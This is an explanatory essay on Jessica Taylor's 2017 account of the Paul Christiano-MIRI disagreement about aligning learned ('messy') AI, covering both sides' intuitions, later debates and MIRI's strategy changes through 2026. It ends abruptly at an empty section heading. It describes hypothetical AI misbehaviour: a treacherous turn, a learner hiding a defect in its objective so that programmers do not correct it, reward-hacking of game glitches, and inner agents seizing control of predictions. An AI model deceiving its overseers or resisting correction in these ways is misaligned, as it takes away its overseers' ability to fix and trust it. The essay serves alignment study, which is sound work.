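# Jessica Taylor's 2017 account of the disagreement between Paul Christiano and MIRI over aligning messy AI

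## The 2017 post and the question it addresses

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In early 2017 Jessica Taylor published a post titled "My current take on the Paul-MIRI disagreement on alignability of messy AI". She was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. "Paul" is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was then at OpenAI. He and MIRI had long disagreed about where alignment research should focus, and Taylor set out 18 intuitions that she thought lay behind the two positions.

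Taylor asks whether research should aim to align "messy" AI or to develop "principled" AI. AI is messy when its makers produced it by search or training and do not understand how it works. They might use gradient descent, the procedure behind modern neural networks, in which a computer adjusts a model's numerical parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on some training task. They might instead use brute-force search, generating and running an enormous number of candidate programs and keeping whichever scores best. In both cases, they understand the search procedure and can measure how well the resulting system performs, but they cannot explain how it reaches its answers.

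The designers of a principled AI understand its reasoning, much as people understand Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of revising degrees of belief in light of evidence. MIRI (2015) used probability theory to illustrate the kind of understanding it wanted. Engineers without the theory might still get fairly far with improvised substitutes, but they could not talk about priors, the probabilities a system starts from, and so could not check for priors of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a system that gives something a prior of zero can never learn that it is true. The engineers also could not prove bounds on a system's errors. Researchers at MIRI tended to believe that similarly large pieces of AI theory were still missing.

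### The people and the setting

Christiano wanted methods for taking whatever technique produces the most capable AI and using it to build an aligned system of about the same power. In its agent foundations programme, MIRI studied idealised models of advanced agents in order to become less confused about them. Taylor puts "MIRI" in quotation marks when she refers to the institute's side because its staff held differing views. She uses the "MIRI view" to mean some combination of the views of co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, researcher Benya Fallenstein and executive director Nate Soares. She thought their views were similar enough to treat together, and that most people meant these views when they spoke of MIRI's.

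Taylor had talked at length with all four people whose views she was describing. Soares confirmed that her list for the agent foundations side resembled some of his own main intuitions. She does not report a similar check with Christiano and says only that she thinks he holds the intuitions she lists for his side, though he did answer questions about his approach in the comments under the post.

Taylor had experience with both programmes. In 2016 she and Soares, with others, co-wrote *Logical Induction*, an agent foundations paper about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which she wrote the same year with Yudkowsky and colleagues, surveys eight research topics on aligning messy systems. The survey is organised around two obstacles, the difficulty of writing down the right objective and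 the need for systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Some of the topics concern supervision, including how a learner could detect cases that its training data leave undecided and query a human, imitate a person at a difficult task, or act in ways that help an overseer judge its work. Others concern restraint, such as limiting side effects or stopping once a goal is "pretty well achieved".

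That agenda lay between the two camps' positions. Much of MIRI's earlier agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014, was about highly reliable agent design, the attempt to understand in general how to build reasoning systems that dependably pursue a given set of objectives. Taylor and colleagues considered this work valuable but separate from their own, and they credited conversations with Christiano for some of their topics.

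The post first appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. In its March 2015 launch notice, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, MIRI described the site as a place for technical discussion of the problems in its own research agenda and similar ones. Taylor could therefore assume readers who knew the vocabulary, which helps explain why she leaves so much undefined. The post was out by 16 February 2017. In its newsletter of that date, MIRI mentioned a post on why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions, a description that fits this one, and announced a follow-up by Taylor on the motivations for highly reliable agent design.

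The AI Alignment Forum later replaced this forum, opening in beta on 10 July 2018 and launching officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum entry *AI Alignment Forum*. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared, built the new forum and tied it closely to LessWrong. Taylor's post and its 43 comments are now on both sites.

### Why compare intuitions

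Taylor looks for the intuitions that motivate each research programme, or that working on it tends to produce, rather than assessing the programmes directly. One reason is that people can agree more easily on how compelling a single intuition is, especially if they set the others aside, than on whether a whole line of research deserves their time. The other is that an inefficient programme may still rest on a good intuition or produce one, so an objection to the programme need not count against the intuition. A reader might accept that many confusing problems have a simple algorithm behind them and still think that MIRI's work on decision theory is a poor way to find such algorithms.

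An intuition in this sense is more than a proposition. Taylor says she usually cannot convey an intuition in text, and the best she can do is write down what someone who has it would feel like saying, or how someone might come to have it. If a passage makes logical sense to a reader but isn't compelling, the reader may lack the intuition.

Considering each intuition separately doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other. Two people who find all 18 compelling could rank them differently and end up in different programmes. Taylor recognises this when she says that the agent foundations list suffices to motivate the programme "at least if one ignores contradictory intuitions for a moment".

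Taylor sorts the intuitions into three groups. Four are common ground, six motivate agent foundations (though Christiano mostly agrees with one of them), and eight motivate Christiano's work on act-based agents. These are AI systems that do what the user would want done now and have no long-term goal of their own.

### Learning problems, alignment and competitiveness

A *learning problem*, in Taylor's usage, is a task on which the AI outputs some information that people could score with less than about two weeks of labour. They don't have to score every output, but they must be able to. Translating a legal contract from French into English is a learning problem, because a couple of bilingual lawyers could grade the result in a day or two. Forecasting how a new pension law will affect a country over the next fifty years is not a learning problem, because judging the forecast requires outcomes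 that are decades away, and two weeks of expert labour would only produce more opinions. Taylor concedes that the category looks a little odd but defends it as a natural one. The distinction is particularly important for messy AI because the usual training methods need scores, and good scores are hard or impossible to get outside learning problems.

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues some combination of different humans' values and does not significantly pursue any other values that could affect the long-term future of humanity. The definition does not specify how much each person's values count, so an aligned AI might not be fair. An aligned AI could also have stray preferences that do no lasting harm, such as a slight bias towards long sentences. It can still make mistakes, including bad ones, because the definition concerns the values it pursues.

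A system is *competitive* if it is nearly as efficient as any other AI system, aligned or not, that people could build. This is a harder standard than matching the best system now running. It is easy to build a system that is only aligned or only competitive. An AI that asked a human committee to approve each step might well be aligned, but it would be far too slow for most work. Christiano had set himself the hard problem of getting both properties in one system. Taylor and colleagues had already drawn on him to explain why this matters. If alignment techniques fail to scale with intelligence, they wrote, a large gap will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. A company or government limited to the safe methods would be constantly tempted to use the unsafe system.

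### Four intuitions that both sides accept

Taylor calls the first shared intuition *weak orthogonality*, meaning that it is possible to build a highly intelligent agent with a silly goal. Her example, a standard one in the field, is an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. This possibility alone would not be very worrying, but Taylor adds that a mind picked roughly at random from the space of possible minds, for example by brute-force search, will probably have values far from human ones. Such a search selects for performance on a test, so it can produce a mind with any goal that leads to good performance.

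Taylor and colleagues retell the old parable of the tank classifier, which is a small case of the same thing. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones and gets suspiciously good results. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. The parallel is partial because a classifier has no goals, but the parable shows how training can produce a rule that fits every example without being the rule the network's makers wanted.

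*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that highly advanced agents, whatever their final goals, will by default adopt certain strategies because these help with nearly any goal. Taylor's examples are acquiring resources and deceiving the operators. The deception could be a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against the people running it. Taylor and colleagues describe how the incentive to deceive arises in a learner that can represent facts about what its programmers believe and want, but whose objective contains a defect. If the programmers discover the defect, they will repair it, and the system will pursue a different objective. That is a bad result by the standard of its current objective, which will probably go unachieved. A learner that can work this out has a reason to hide the defect. The argument requires only a goal and enough understanding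 of the situation, not malice or an instinct for self-preservation. In 2016 the support for it was theoretical, consisting of discussions by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a simple formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

*Edge instantiation* concerns objectives that people write down themselves. Taylor says that for most objectives that naively seem useful, the highest-scoring outcome is "weird" in a way that is bad for human values. An objective usually mentions a few features of the world and omits the rest, and a strong optimiser will sacrifice any amount of what the objective omits for a little more of what it mentions. For example, a reinforcement learner (a program that learns by trial and error from rewards) playing a video game for points will exploit a glitch that yields enormous scores and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. Researchers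 had already seen such behaviour in experiments with a fairly weak learner. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they find more of the loopholes.

The stakes are higher outside games. Taylor and colleagues imagine researchers who ask an advanced system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies. They would be less happy with a plan to build many robotic laboratories at great cost to the biosphere, even though it would also meet their request and might well find a cure faster.

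The natural response is to forbid the robotic laboratories. *Patch resistance*, the last of the four, is the claim that this seldom works, because a patch for one specific failure leaves the underlying problem in place and leads to further unintended solutions. With robotic laboratories off the table, the best remaining plan might involve some other drastic measure that nobody thought to exclude. Patches usually help with ordinary software because bugs don't adapt to them, but an optimiser keeps searching for the highest score among the remaining options. Spam filters face a mild form of this problem when spammers rewrite their messages to suit the latest filter. Taylor and colleagues therefore considered a safety measure unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended, as most patches do, on a system failing to discover some discoverable fact or to think of some particular strategy.

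Anyone who accepts all four has to give up two simple plans. One is to train a powerful system, watch it behave well in tests and release it. But a system with the wrong goals might behave just as well. The other is to write down a sensible objective and correct it as problems come up. Christiano and MIRI both rejected these plans but disagreed about what to do instead.

### Messy parts in a principled design

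Taylor says the MIRI side would allow a KANSI AI to contain messy components, provided that the designers significantly restrict those components' capabilities. KANSI stands for "known-algorithm non-self-improving", which means that the designers know the algorithms the system runs on and the system does not redesign itself into something more capable. The dispute is therefore not between people who would use machine learning and people who would not.

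AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, shows how messy and well-understood parts can fit together, although it wasn't designed as a KANSI system. Its programmers understand the tree search they wrote to look ahead through possible moves. The neural networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions are messy, but they take in Go positions and output move probabilities and evaluations, which leaves them little opportunity to do anything else. The argument for deception would begin to apply to a network that understood the world broadly enough to model its own operators.

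Taylor points out that the restriction is unnecessary if messy AI can be aligned in general. Designers could then make learned components as capable as training allows, and keeping them weak would needlessly sacrifice efficiency. So the two sides disagree about how much power anyone can safely give to a component that nobody understands.

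## The case for designing AI on understood principles

In intuitions 5 to 9, Taylor explains why MIRI is reluctant to give much power to components that nobody understands. The argument is that many confusing problems have a simple algorithm behind them, but AI researchers mostly leave these problems unsolved and let trained systems work around them. Solving them for intelligence would give researchers a reason to think an AI is aligned. Until then, on this view, any confidence that it is aligned is suspect. One commenter summarised this as a call to understand the principles of intelligence well enough to ensure that AIs think as humans do, and Taylor replied that this was roughly right.

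### Finding the algorithm behind a confusion

A *cognitive reduction* resolves a confusion by finding the algorithm that would produce it. Taylor's example is free will. She credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with a reduction of it and says that Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong contain essentially the same one. Someone making a decision imagines several actions, works out what would follow from each and picks the best. Until they finish, they have to treat every action as possible, because they don't yet know which one they will pick. A deterministic program that chose this way would have to do the same. On this account, the sense that several futures are open comes from how choosing works, and people can have it whether or not physics is deterministic.

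Intuition 5 is that this method often works, even on problems that look messy or subjective. Intuition 6 is that people who don't use it tend to label what confuses them instead of resolving it. For example, a philosopher might explain free choice by saying that humans have a faculty of will. This names the puzzle, but nobody could write a program from it. Taylor thinks most discussion of free will still contains confusions that Dennett's reduction could resolve.

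Intuition 7 is that mainstream AI research hides confusions in the same way. Taylor's example is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but would take too long to work out. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic could in principle determine whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, but without a computer they would have to guess. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might do so very well, but its engineers still wouldn't know how a reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved statements, because the method would be hidden in the network's parameters. Taylor therefore expects mainstream research to be an inefficient way to learn about the confusing parts of intelligence,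 however good it is at producing capable systems.

All this assumes that intelligence has simple principles for researchers to find. Commenters were still arguing about this in August 2026 on *What just happened* (2026), a LessWrong retrospective on AI alignment. One thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any theory of it would need absurd simplifications. Another replied that motion, life and mathematical reasoning could have looked just as hopeless before Newton, Darwin and Turing, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that people don't yet understand. This is a good reason not to rule out a theory of intelligence, but the examples are all subjects where somebody found a theory, so they can't show how likely that is to happen again.

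### A reason to think an AI aligned

According to Intuition 8, a successful theory would provide an idealised algorithm, which researchers would distil from observations of how intelligence feels from the inside. Taylor's example is minimax, a method of planning for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The planner assumes that the opponent will answer each move with the reply that is worst for the planner, and picks the move with the best worst case. If one move leads to a score of 3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to 1 or 2, minimax values the first at −5 and the second at 1, so it picks the second. A program can look further ahead by applying the same rule at every later turn. Taylor points out that someone could have derived minimax by observing what people do in their heads when they play games.

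The designers of an AI that approximates minimax can explain its moves, because it makes each one for the same reason an idealized human would. Taylor conceded in the comments that this explanation relies heavily on the word "idealized", since people don't actually play chess by minimax. For an AI meant to assist humans, she suggested that designers imagine the mental steps they would take if they were assisting aliens.

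Explaining how a planner gets from its objective to a move doesn't make the objective a good one. For example, a minimax program will play to lose if someone reverses the sign of the scores. Taylor acknowledged this limit in her follow-up post on highly reliable agent design. Designers who understand an AI's reasoning still have to direct it towards the right objective, so the research addresses only part of the alignment problem.

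Intuition 9 is about designers who lack such a theory. They can't give this kind of explanation, so they need a very different reason to think their AI is aligned, and Taylor finds it hard to imagine what that could be. This argument is weak, because there may be a reason nobody has thought of yet. But the intuitions both sides share give it some support, since they already rule out the most obvious alternative, that the AI behaves well in tests.

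### Reasoning rules that generalise

Intuition 10 concerns tasks that are not learning problems, meaning that people can't easily score the results. Taylor expects that agents can learn simple rules for making good judgements and apply them correctly to such tasks. Humans seem to show that this is possible. For example, scientists make predictions about far-away galaxies from indirect observations alone, though they can never check the galaxies' actual state.

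A developer might get agents with rules that generalise by brute force, searching for agents that do well on small tasks and hoping that they also do well on large ones. By weak orthogonality, these agents could still have the wrong goals. To compete with them, an aligned AI needs its own way of acquiring such rules. Christiano mostly agreed with this intuition and favoured an agent foundations approach to the problem, though one significantly different from MIRI's agenda.

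When a commenter said they didn't follow the point about misalignment, Taylor gave an example. A developer collects many games and machine learning tasks that together seem to require general intelligence. The developer then searches for a short program that takes in a lot of Internet data and outputs a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well on many of these tasks. The developer then uses the program on substantially different tasks in the real world.

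One program that could pass the test simulates a universe with some randomness in its physics and an input-output terminal somewhere inside it. The program restarts the simulation until somebody in the universe uses the terminal, then sends them the Internet data and returns their reply as its policy. The program can be short because it needs to contain only the laws of physics and a few instructions about the terminal, not what develops in the universe.

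Over enough runs, some universe will produce a civilisation that finds the terminal. Its members can work out from the Internet data how people outside will use their answer. They probably don't share human values, so they have a reason to attempt a treacherous turn by sending a policy that does well on the developer's tasks and pursues their own goals later.

Taylor puts the chance that this program produces an unaligned general AI at more than one in a billion, which she considers non-negligible. One in a billion is about 2⁻³⁰, so a version that reliably produced such an AI would need only about 30 extra bits to specify which random run to use. A program that spelled out intelligent reasoning directly could easily be longer than that.

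Nobody could run such a program, because simulating whole universes would take too much computation. The example is therefore weak evidence of what gradient descent is likely to find, but it shows that a search for short programs with high scores can succeed completely and still return something with the wrong goals. Taylor thinks the same is true of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. She cites an argument by Christiano that agents inside some of those explanations would come to control the predictions.

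### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

In a follow-up post, Taylor distinguishes *top-level reasoning*, which the designers understand, from *subsystem reasoning*, which the top level produces and which the designers, by default, don't understand at the level of algorithms. In the simulated-universe example, the search for a short program is top-level reasoning, and the civilisation's planning is subsystem reasoning. AlphaGo's tree search and training procedure are top-level, and whatever its neural networks do is subsystem reasoning. Taylor thinks the top level explains most of AlphaGo's performance. With Solomonoff induction, or a genetic search for good game-playing programs, she expects the subsystems to take over given enough computation.

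She uses this distinction to reconstruct MIRI's main concern. MIRI's researchers expected that the first AI capable of a "pivotal act", an act that decisively changes the world's strategic situation, would be good at *consequentialist reasoning*. This means predicting the effects of actions and using the predictions to plan, as people do in multi-year projects. On the default path of AI development, researchers would not understand this kind of reasoning well enough to build it into the top level, so it would appear in a subsystem with a more or less random goal, with catastrophic results.

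Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose conversation with Taylor had led to the post, was most sceptical of the premise that such an AI must reason about consequences in general. He thought it might do so only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does without any conception of the physical world. He also had some sense that selection would push the goal towards something reasonable, though the case of Solomonoff induction made him less sure. Taylor shared some of his doubt about the premise, but replied that selection probably doesn't constrain goals very much because of instrumental convergence. She noted that tree search already handles part of the problem of logical uncertainty without a full theory, apparently with no trouble so far.

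Taylor had written that, in MIRI's view, there is a small core of good consequentialist reasoning that is important for AI capabilities. Soares corrected this, saying his intuition was more that people who understand this core can design systems in which the reasoning happens in transparent boxes instead of black ones. He expected that others could build highly capable AI without understanding the core, and said he would be less worried if they couldn't. The success of systems that nobody understands therefore doesn't count against his position.

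This concern does not fully explain MIRI's choice of research topics. Someone who accepts that researchers need to understand good reasoning could ignore decision theory and study how to train systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. Taylor says MIRI's focus on problems like decision theory came mostly from intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

### Whether safety needs a mathematical theory

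Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, debated a stricter version of intuition 9 in the comments under Taylor's original post. Christiano had written that people fear powerful AI systems for particular reasons, and that they could stop worrying about a system to which none of those reasons applied. Kosoy asked how anyone could know this without a mathematical theory that explained why the system was safe. A superintelligent AI can outsmart humans, so people can't predict its actions in detail. They would need some other way to know that it won't harm them, and Kosoy doubted that anything but mathematics could provide one.

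She allowed one kind of exception, an AI run entirely inside encryption with the key kept far away, which could be safe without any theory of intelligence. But such an AI probably couldn't also be powerful enough to protect people from malicious AIs, which was one of the things she thought an aligned system had to do.

Christiano replied with a different example, a system that people expect to be intelligent only to the extent that it imitates intelligent human behaviour. If the human is trustworthy, the system could seem unproblematic even without new theory. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such a system, let alone one that could compete with the best reinforcement learners. He also argued that being able to outsmart humans is not enough for a system to cause trouble, because it must also be effectively optimising for some inhuman goal.

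Kosoy objected that the imitator would be "merely" human and not superintelligent. She could imagine reducing the risk from AI by emulating human brains at enormous speed and using them to gain absolute power, but she didn't think this was what people usually meant by solving alignment. The more the builders relied on learning rather than direct emulation, the more she would worry that the copy's values were subtly wrong. An AI meant to defend humanity from other AIs will also have to acquire and protect resources, which is the behaviour people fear from misaligned AIs.

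Christiano's example shows that, even without a new theory of intelligence, people could have a reason to trust a system. But that reason depends on the system resembling a human, so it weakens as the system becomes more capable than the human it imitates. In a related exchange, he argued that people could rule out a treacherous turn informally by tracking what the training optimises, including whether it could have optimised the evidence they rely on. This could work for more capable systems, but someone would have to do the analysis for a real one.

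### Whether the theory would apply to real systems

Even if safety does need a theory, MIRI might have been developing the wrong one. Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, gave this possibility a lot of weight in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed cases for MIRI's research before he settled on a simple one. His case was that people who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes in designing it, and that even a minor mistake could be catastrophic.

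Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that an advanced AI would be worrying if nobody could describe what it was doing. But he thought MIRI's work had only about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. He had found no case of anyone using a complete description of reasoning from first principles to design or repair a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning, had inspired some machine learning researchers but did not explain how their systems work. MIRI's research also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and their responses suggested that other safety research had more potential to reduce the risks.

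Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising than MIRI's, especially research on training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that humans endorsed. He gave MIRI's work a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured and people did relatively little other alignment research. With a reasonable amount of other research, his estimate fell to about 10%. He still wanted somebody to fund MIRI's work, partly because few would and partly because people he respected at MIRI were much more optimistic than he was.

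In his reply, Soares said he feared mistakes that seem small early on but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this was still a major source of security flaws. He didn't expect AI code to be bug-free or proven safe, but he expected theory to help with many kinds of failure at once, as Bayesian ideas had in machine learning.

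Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to these debates, worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Christiano agreed with the basic point but said his proposals were easier to criticise usefully because they were more concrete, down to pseudocode and code. He also thought many of the problems found in his approach would come up in MIRI's too. Solomonoff induction, for instance, has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Wei Dai's objection is a good reason to distrust Dewey's 75%, but a weaker reason to distrust the 25%, which Dewey based mainly on the record of theories like MIRI's.

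In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022), Issa Rice and David Manheim distinguished four arguments for the research: incidental utility (it may have useful by-products), deconfusion (it may clarify thinking about AI), precise specification (it may lead to an exact specification of a safe system) and prediction (it may help people predict what AI systems will do). Dewey's doubts about applying the theory to real systems most weaken the argument from precise specification. Clearer thinking could help people even if no real AI ever matched the theory. By 2026 some people in the field expected less than that. In the comments on *What just happened*, an early contributor to agent foundations called the field extremely fun mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems that companies were then developing.

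### MIRI's change of course

In 2017 MIRI also began trying to build AI on understood principles. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), this mostly unpublished research, which was separate from the agent foundations work, sought new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent and would be easier to align. By the end of 2020, Soares judged that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. They also remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals.

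MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Soares and Yudkowsky now believed that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting to align such AI. At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, whose members planned to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* attributed the decision to Soares and Yudkowsky's growing pessimism about whether such work would produce significant results in time. That December, MIRI's *2024 End-of-Year Update* judged that alignment research across the whole field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

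MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would develop the theory before others built superintelligent AI without it, but these decisions don't show that they had changed their minds about intuitions 5 to 9. Their suspicion of AI that nobody understands became the basis of a public campaign. MIRI's *2025 Fundraiser* quotes the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares and Yudkowsky published that year: if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

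By then MIRI was doing only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. It raised about $3.4 million in its 2025 fundraiser, and its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports further gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. In 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos, including one on China's willingness to cooperate on AI governance, and had started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch.

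## The case for aligning learned systems

Taylor believes that intuitions 11 to 18 motivate Christiano's research. They support taking the learning techniques that already produce the most capable AI and trying to align the resulting systems, until researchers either succeed or find out why they can't. Christiano didn't think researchers needed a theory of intelligence before they could work on alignment.

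### Solutions and obstructions

Intuition 11 is that almost every technical problem is either tractable or intractable for a good reason. Taylor traces it to Christiano's experience with technical research. Her example is a model that learns to predict one quantity from another, as a medical model might predict a diagnosis from a scan. Statisticians can give good guarantees about how well the model will do if the new scans come from the same mix of patients and machines as the training scans, but not if a classifier can easily tell the new scans from the old ones.

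Suppose all the new scans come from a different make of machine. Two models could agree on every training scan and disagree on every new one. Their training scores would be identical, so no one could tell from the data which model to trust. Taylor calls this a *fundamental obstruction*, a clear reason why a whole class of solutions can't work. The same obstruction applies to alignment, because an AI that planned a treacherous turn could also look perfect on its training data.

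Taylor allows one exception, for NP-complete problems such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody had a good argument in 2017 that such a method is impossible, and nobody has one now. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that the question of whether one exists, known as P versus NP, was still open and that researchers had no good approach to it. The question has been open for 55 years (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026), though most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

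In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of P≠NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The two companies had earlier refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time to solve. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P≠NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the proofs.

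The proofs fit intuition 11, since they showed why a problem that had long looked hard was hard. But finding the reason took almost half a century, and the refutation shows that a respected conjecture about what is intractable can be wrong. Even if every problem has a solution or an obstruction, researchers may not find either in time. Taylor points out that a boundary can be useful before anyone proves it. NP-hardness, for example, is useful for separating problems that people can expect to solve efficiently from those they can't.

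Intuition 12 describes a method in which researchers propose an obvious solution, look for a good reason why it and everything like it must fail, and use what they learn to propose another. In alignment, they would start with the most ambitious goal, an aligned AI that competes with deep learning by using the same techniques. If they found an obstruction, they would learn from it which part of the goal to relax. The obstruction could also help convince others that they need to coordinate, because aligned AI would then be at a disadvantage against unaligned AI. Taylor thinks this strategy partly explains why Christiano's research looks so optimistic. He was pursuing the full goal until something ruled it out, which doesn't mean he expected to reach it.

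### Making any capability an aligned one

Intuition 13 is that researchers should look for ways to turn arbitrary AI capabilities into equally powerful aligned ones. Safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so they probably won't invent the most powerful techniques themselves. An aligned AI that used only techniques they had invented would be uncompetitive.

Taylor describes the method as starting from the reason an unaligned AI would be competent. Researchers should then be able to build an aligned AI that is competent for the same reason, or else find an obstruction. For example, the unaligned AI might be competent because gradient descent found parameters that score well on a proxy for competence. Researchers would then build the aligned AI by using gradient descent with a proxy for both competence and alignment. Most of the difficulty is in the proxy because, given edge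 instantiation and patch resistance, a strong optimiser will exploit whatever a measure of alignment leaves out.

In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that the search for obstructions would get far. He argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible minds, so there is unlikely to be a fundamental reason why people can't build one. He thought they would probably take much more time and money to build than unaligned AIs, for many messy reasons. Christiano replied that he wanted a transformation that would turn an arbitrary AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of work, not only an aligned AI.

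Wei Dai asked whether this meant a single transformation that works for every AI and preserves its efficiency. He thought it obvious that no such transformation exists. Christiano then restated the goal. He wanted a general recipe for each research programme that might produce powerful AI, such as the search for better deep learning models and optimisation algorithms. The recipe would use the programme's hardware, models and algorithms to produce a benign AI that could compete with the programme's own. He conceded that a fixed amount of extra work was too much to ask, but thought the extra work should be *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the work required by the programme itself.

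He expected such recipes to exist for some programmes and not for others. If he could show that a programme had none, he thought he could convince people to treat it with care. Wei Dai objected that even a recipe for every programme might not be enough, because somebody could combine the products of two programmes that each had a recipe into an unaligned AI that no aligned AI could match with sublinear overhead. Dai argued that researchers would have to treat the whole world as one programme to say anything meaningful.

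Christiano's answer was to get A working, then B, then both together, prioritising the combinations people seemed likely to use. He expected researchers who could handle A and B separately could often handle the combination, though some interactions would cause new problems. This is a reasonable way to work, but by adopting it Christiano concedes much of Wei Dai's point, because a recipe for each programme no longer guarantees safety. Christiano said the plan was unlikely to succeed without new abstractions.

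### How much alignment costs

Another commenter expected strong trade-offs between safety and performance. Christiano agreed that alignment adds some overhead, since people were already spending time on it, but asked how much. Building an aligned system might take 0.1% or 1,000% more work, and running it might cost 0.1% or 1,000% more. He had seen no strong argument that the overhead had to be linear, and guessed that it was sublinear. For a programme that cost a hundred times as much, linear overhead would mean a hundred times as much alignment work, while overhead that grew with the square root of the programme's cost would mean only ten times as much.

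Wei Dai had given some reasons to expect a large overhead. An AI with complex human values, or with a human controller at its core, is more complicated than a paperclip maximiser, and so takes more resources to design, maintain and secure. Its builders would also risk losing its alignment each time they improved the design. These burdens recur with every new version, which suggests that the overhead is linear, but neither side supported its arguments with measurements.

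Christiano did have a candidate for an obstruction, namely algorithms that build a model of a human and then optimise over that model to do useful work. For example, a translation system could learn how humans judge translations and then choose the one its model rates highest. Edge instantiation suggests why such a system might be hard to align. The top-rated text might exploit a quirk in the modelled person's judgement, for example by sounding fluent while misstating the original. A less thorough search would avoid some of these texts but might also miss the best accurate translations.

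Christiano thought this example could well be insurmountable, in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible. Earlier obstructions had come to seem surmountable, but he found it entirely plausible that one would eventually prove insurmountable. If that happened, he hoped to state exactly what people can't do both efficiently and safely.

### Why learned systems and narrow values

Intuition 18 is that the details of good reasoning may be as messy as biology, which has some large-scale principles, such as evolution, but is otherwise poorly captured by simple rules. Taylor finds support for this in the history of AI. Researchers have often tried to formalise an idealised version of how humans do something, and this hasn't always led to the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggests that the most effective way for an AI to get good rules of reasoning is usually to learn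 them. This is evidence about how to make AI capable, not about whether anyone can make the learned rules safe.

Intuition 15 is that there are important reasons to focus on foreseeable AI technology. Taylor refers readers to other posts for these reasons, saying only that they favour work on systems that solve learning problems. One obvious reason is that researchers can run experiments on such systems. The focus on foreseeable technology has held up well, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.

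Intuition 14 concerns what the AI should pursue. A person's *narrow values* are what they want in the near term, including getting a task done well and keeping their options open. For example, someone who asks an AI to prepare a tax return wants an accurate return and continued control of their money. The AI can provide both without working out everything the person would value after long reflection. If it also preserves the conditions for that reflection, the person can reflect later.

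This approach would let researchers avoid several problems on the agent foundations agenda. That agenda often starts with an ideal agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically. Researchers then ask how a real agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, could approximate the ideal. This question leads to decision theory and to *ontology identification*, the problem of connecting a goal to the right things when an AI changes its picture of the world. But humans may not have a utility function or a decision theory yet, and Taylor sees no clear argument that an AI needs either to help them with their narrow values. She thinks Christiano has a strong intuition that these problems are the wrong place to start.

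### Overseeing more work than people can check

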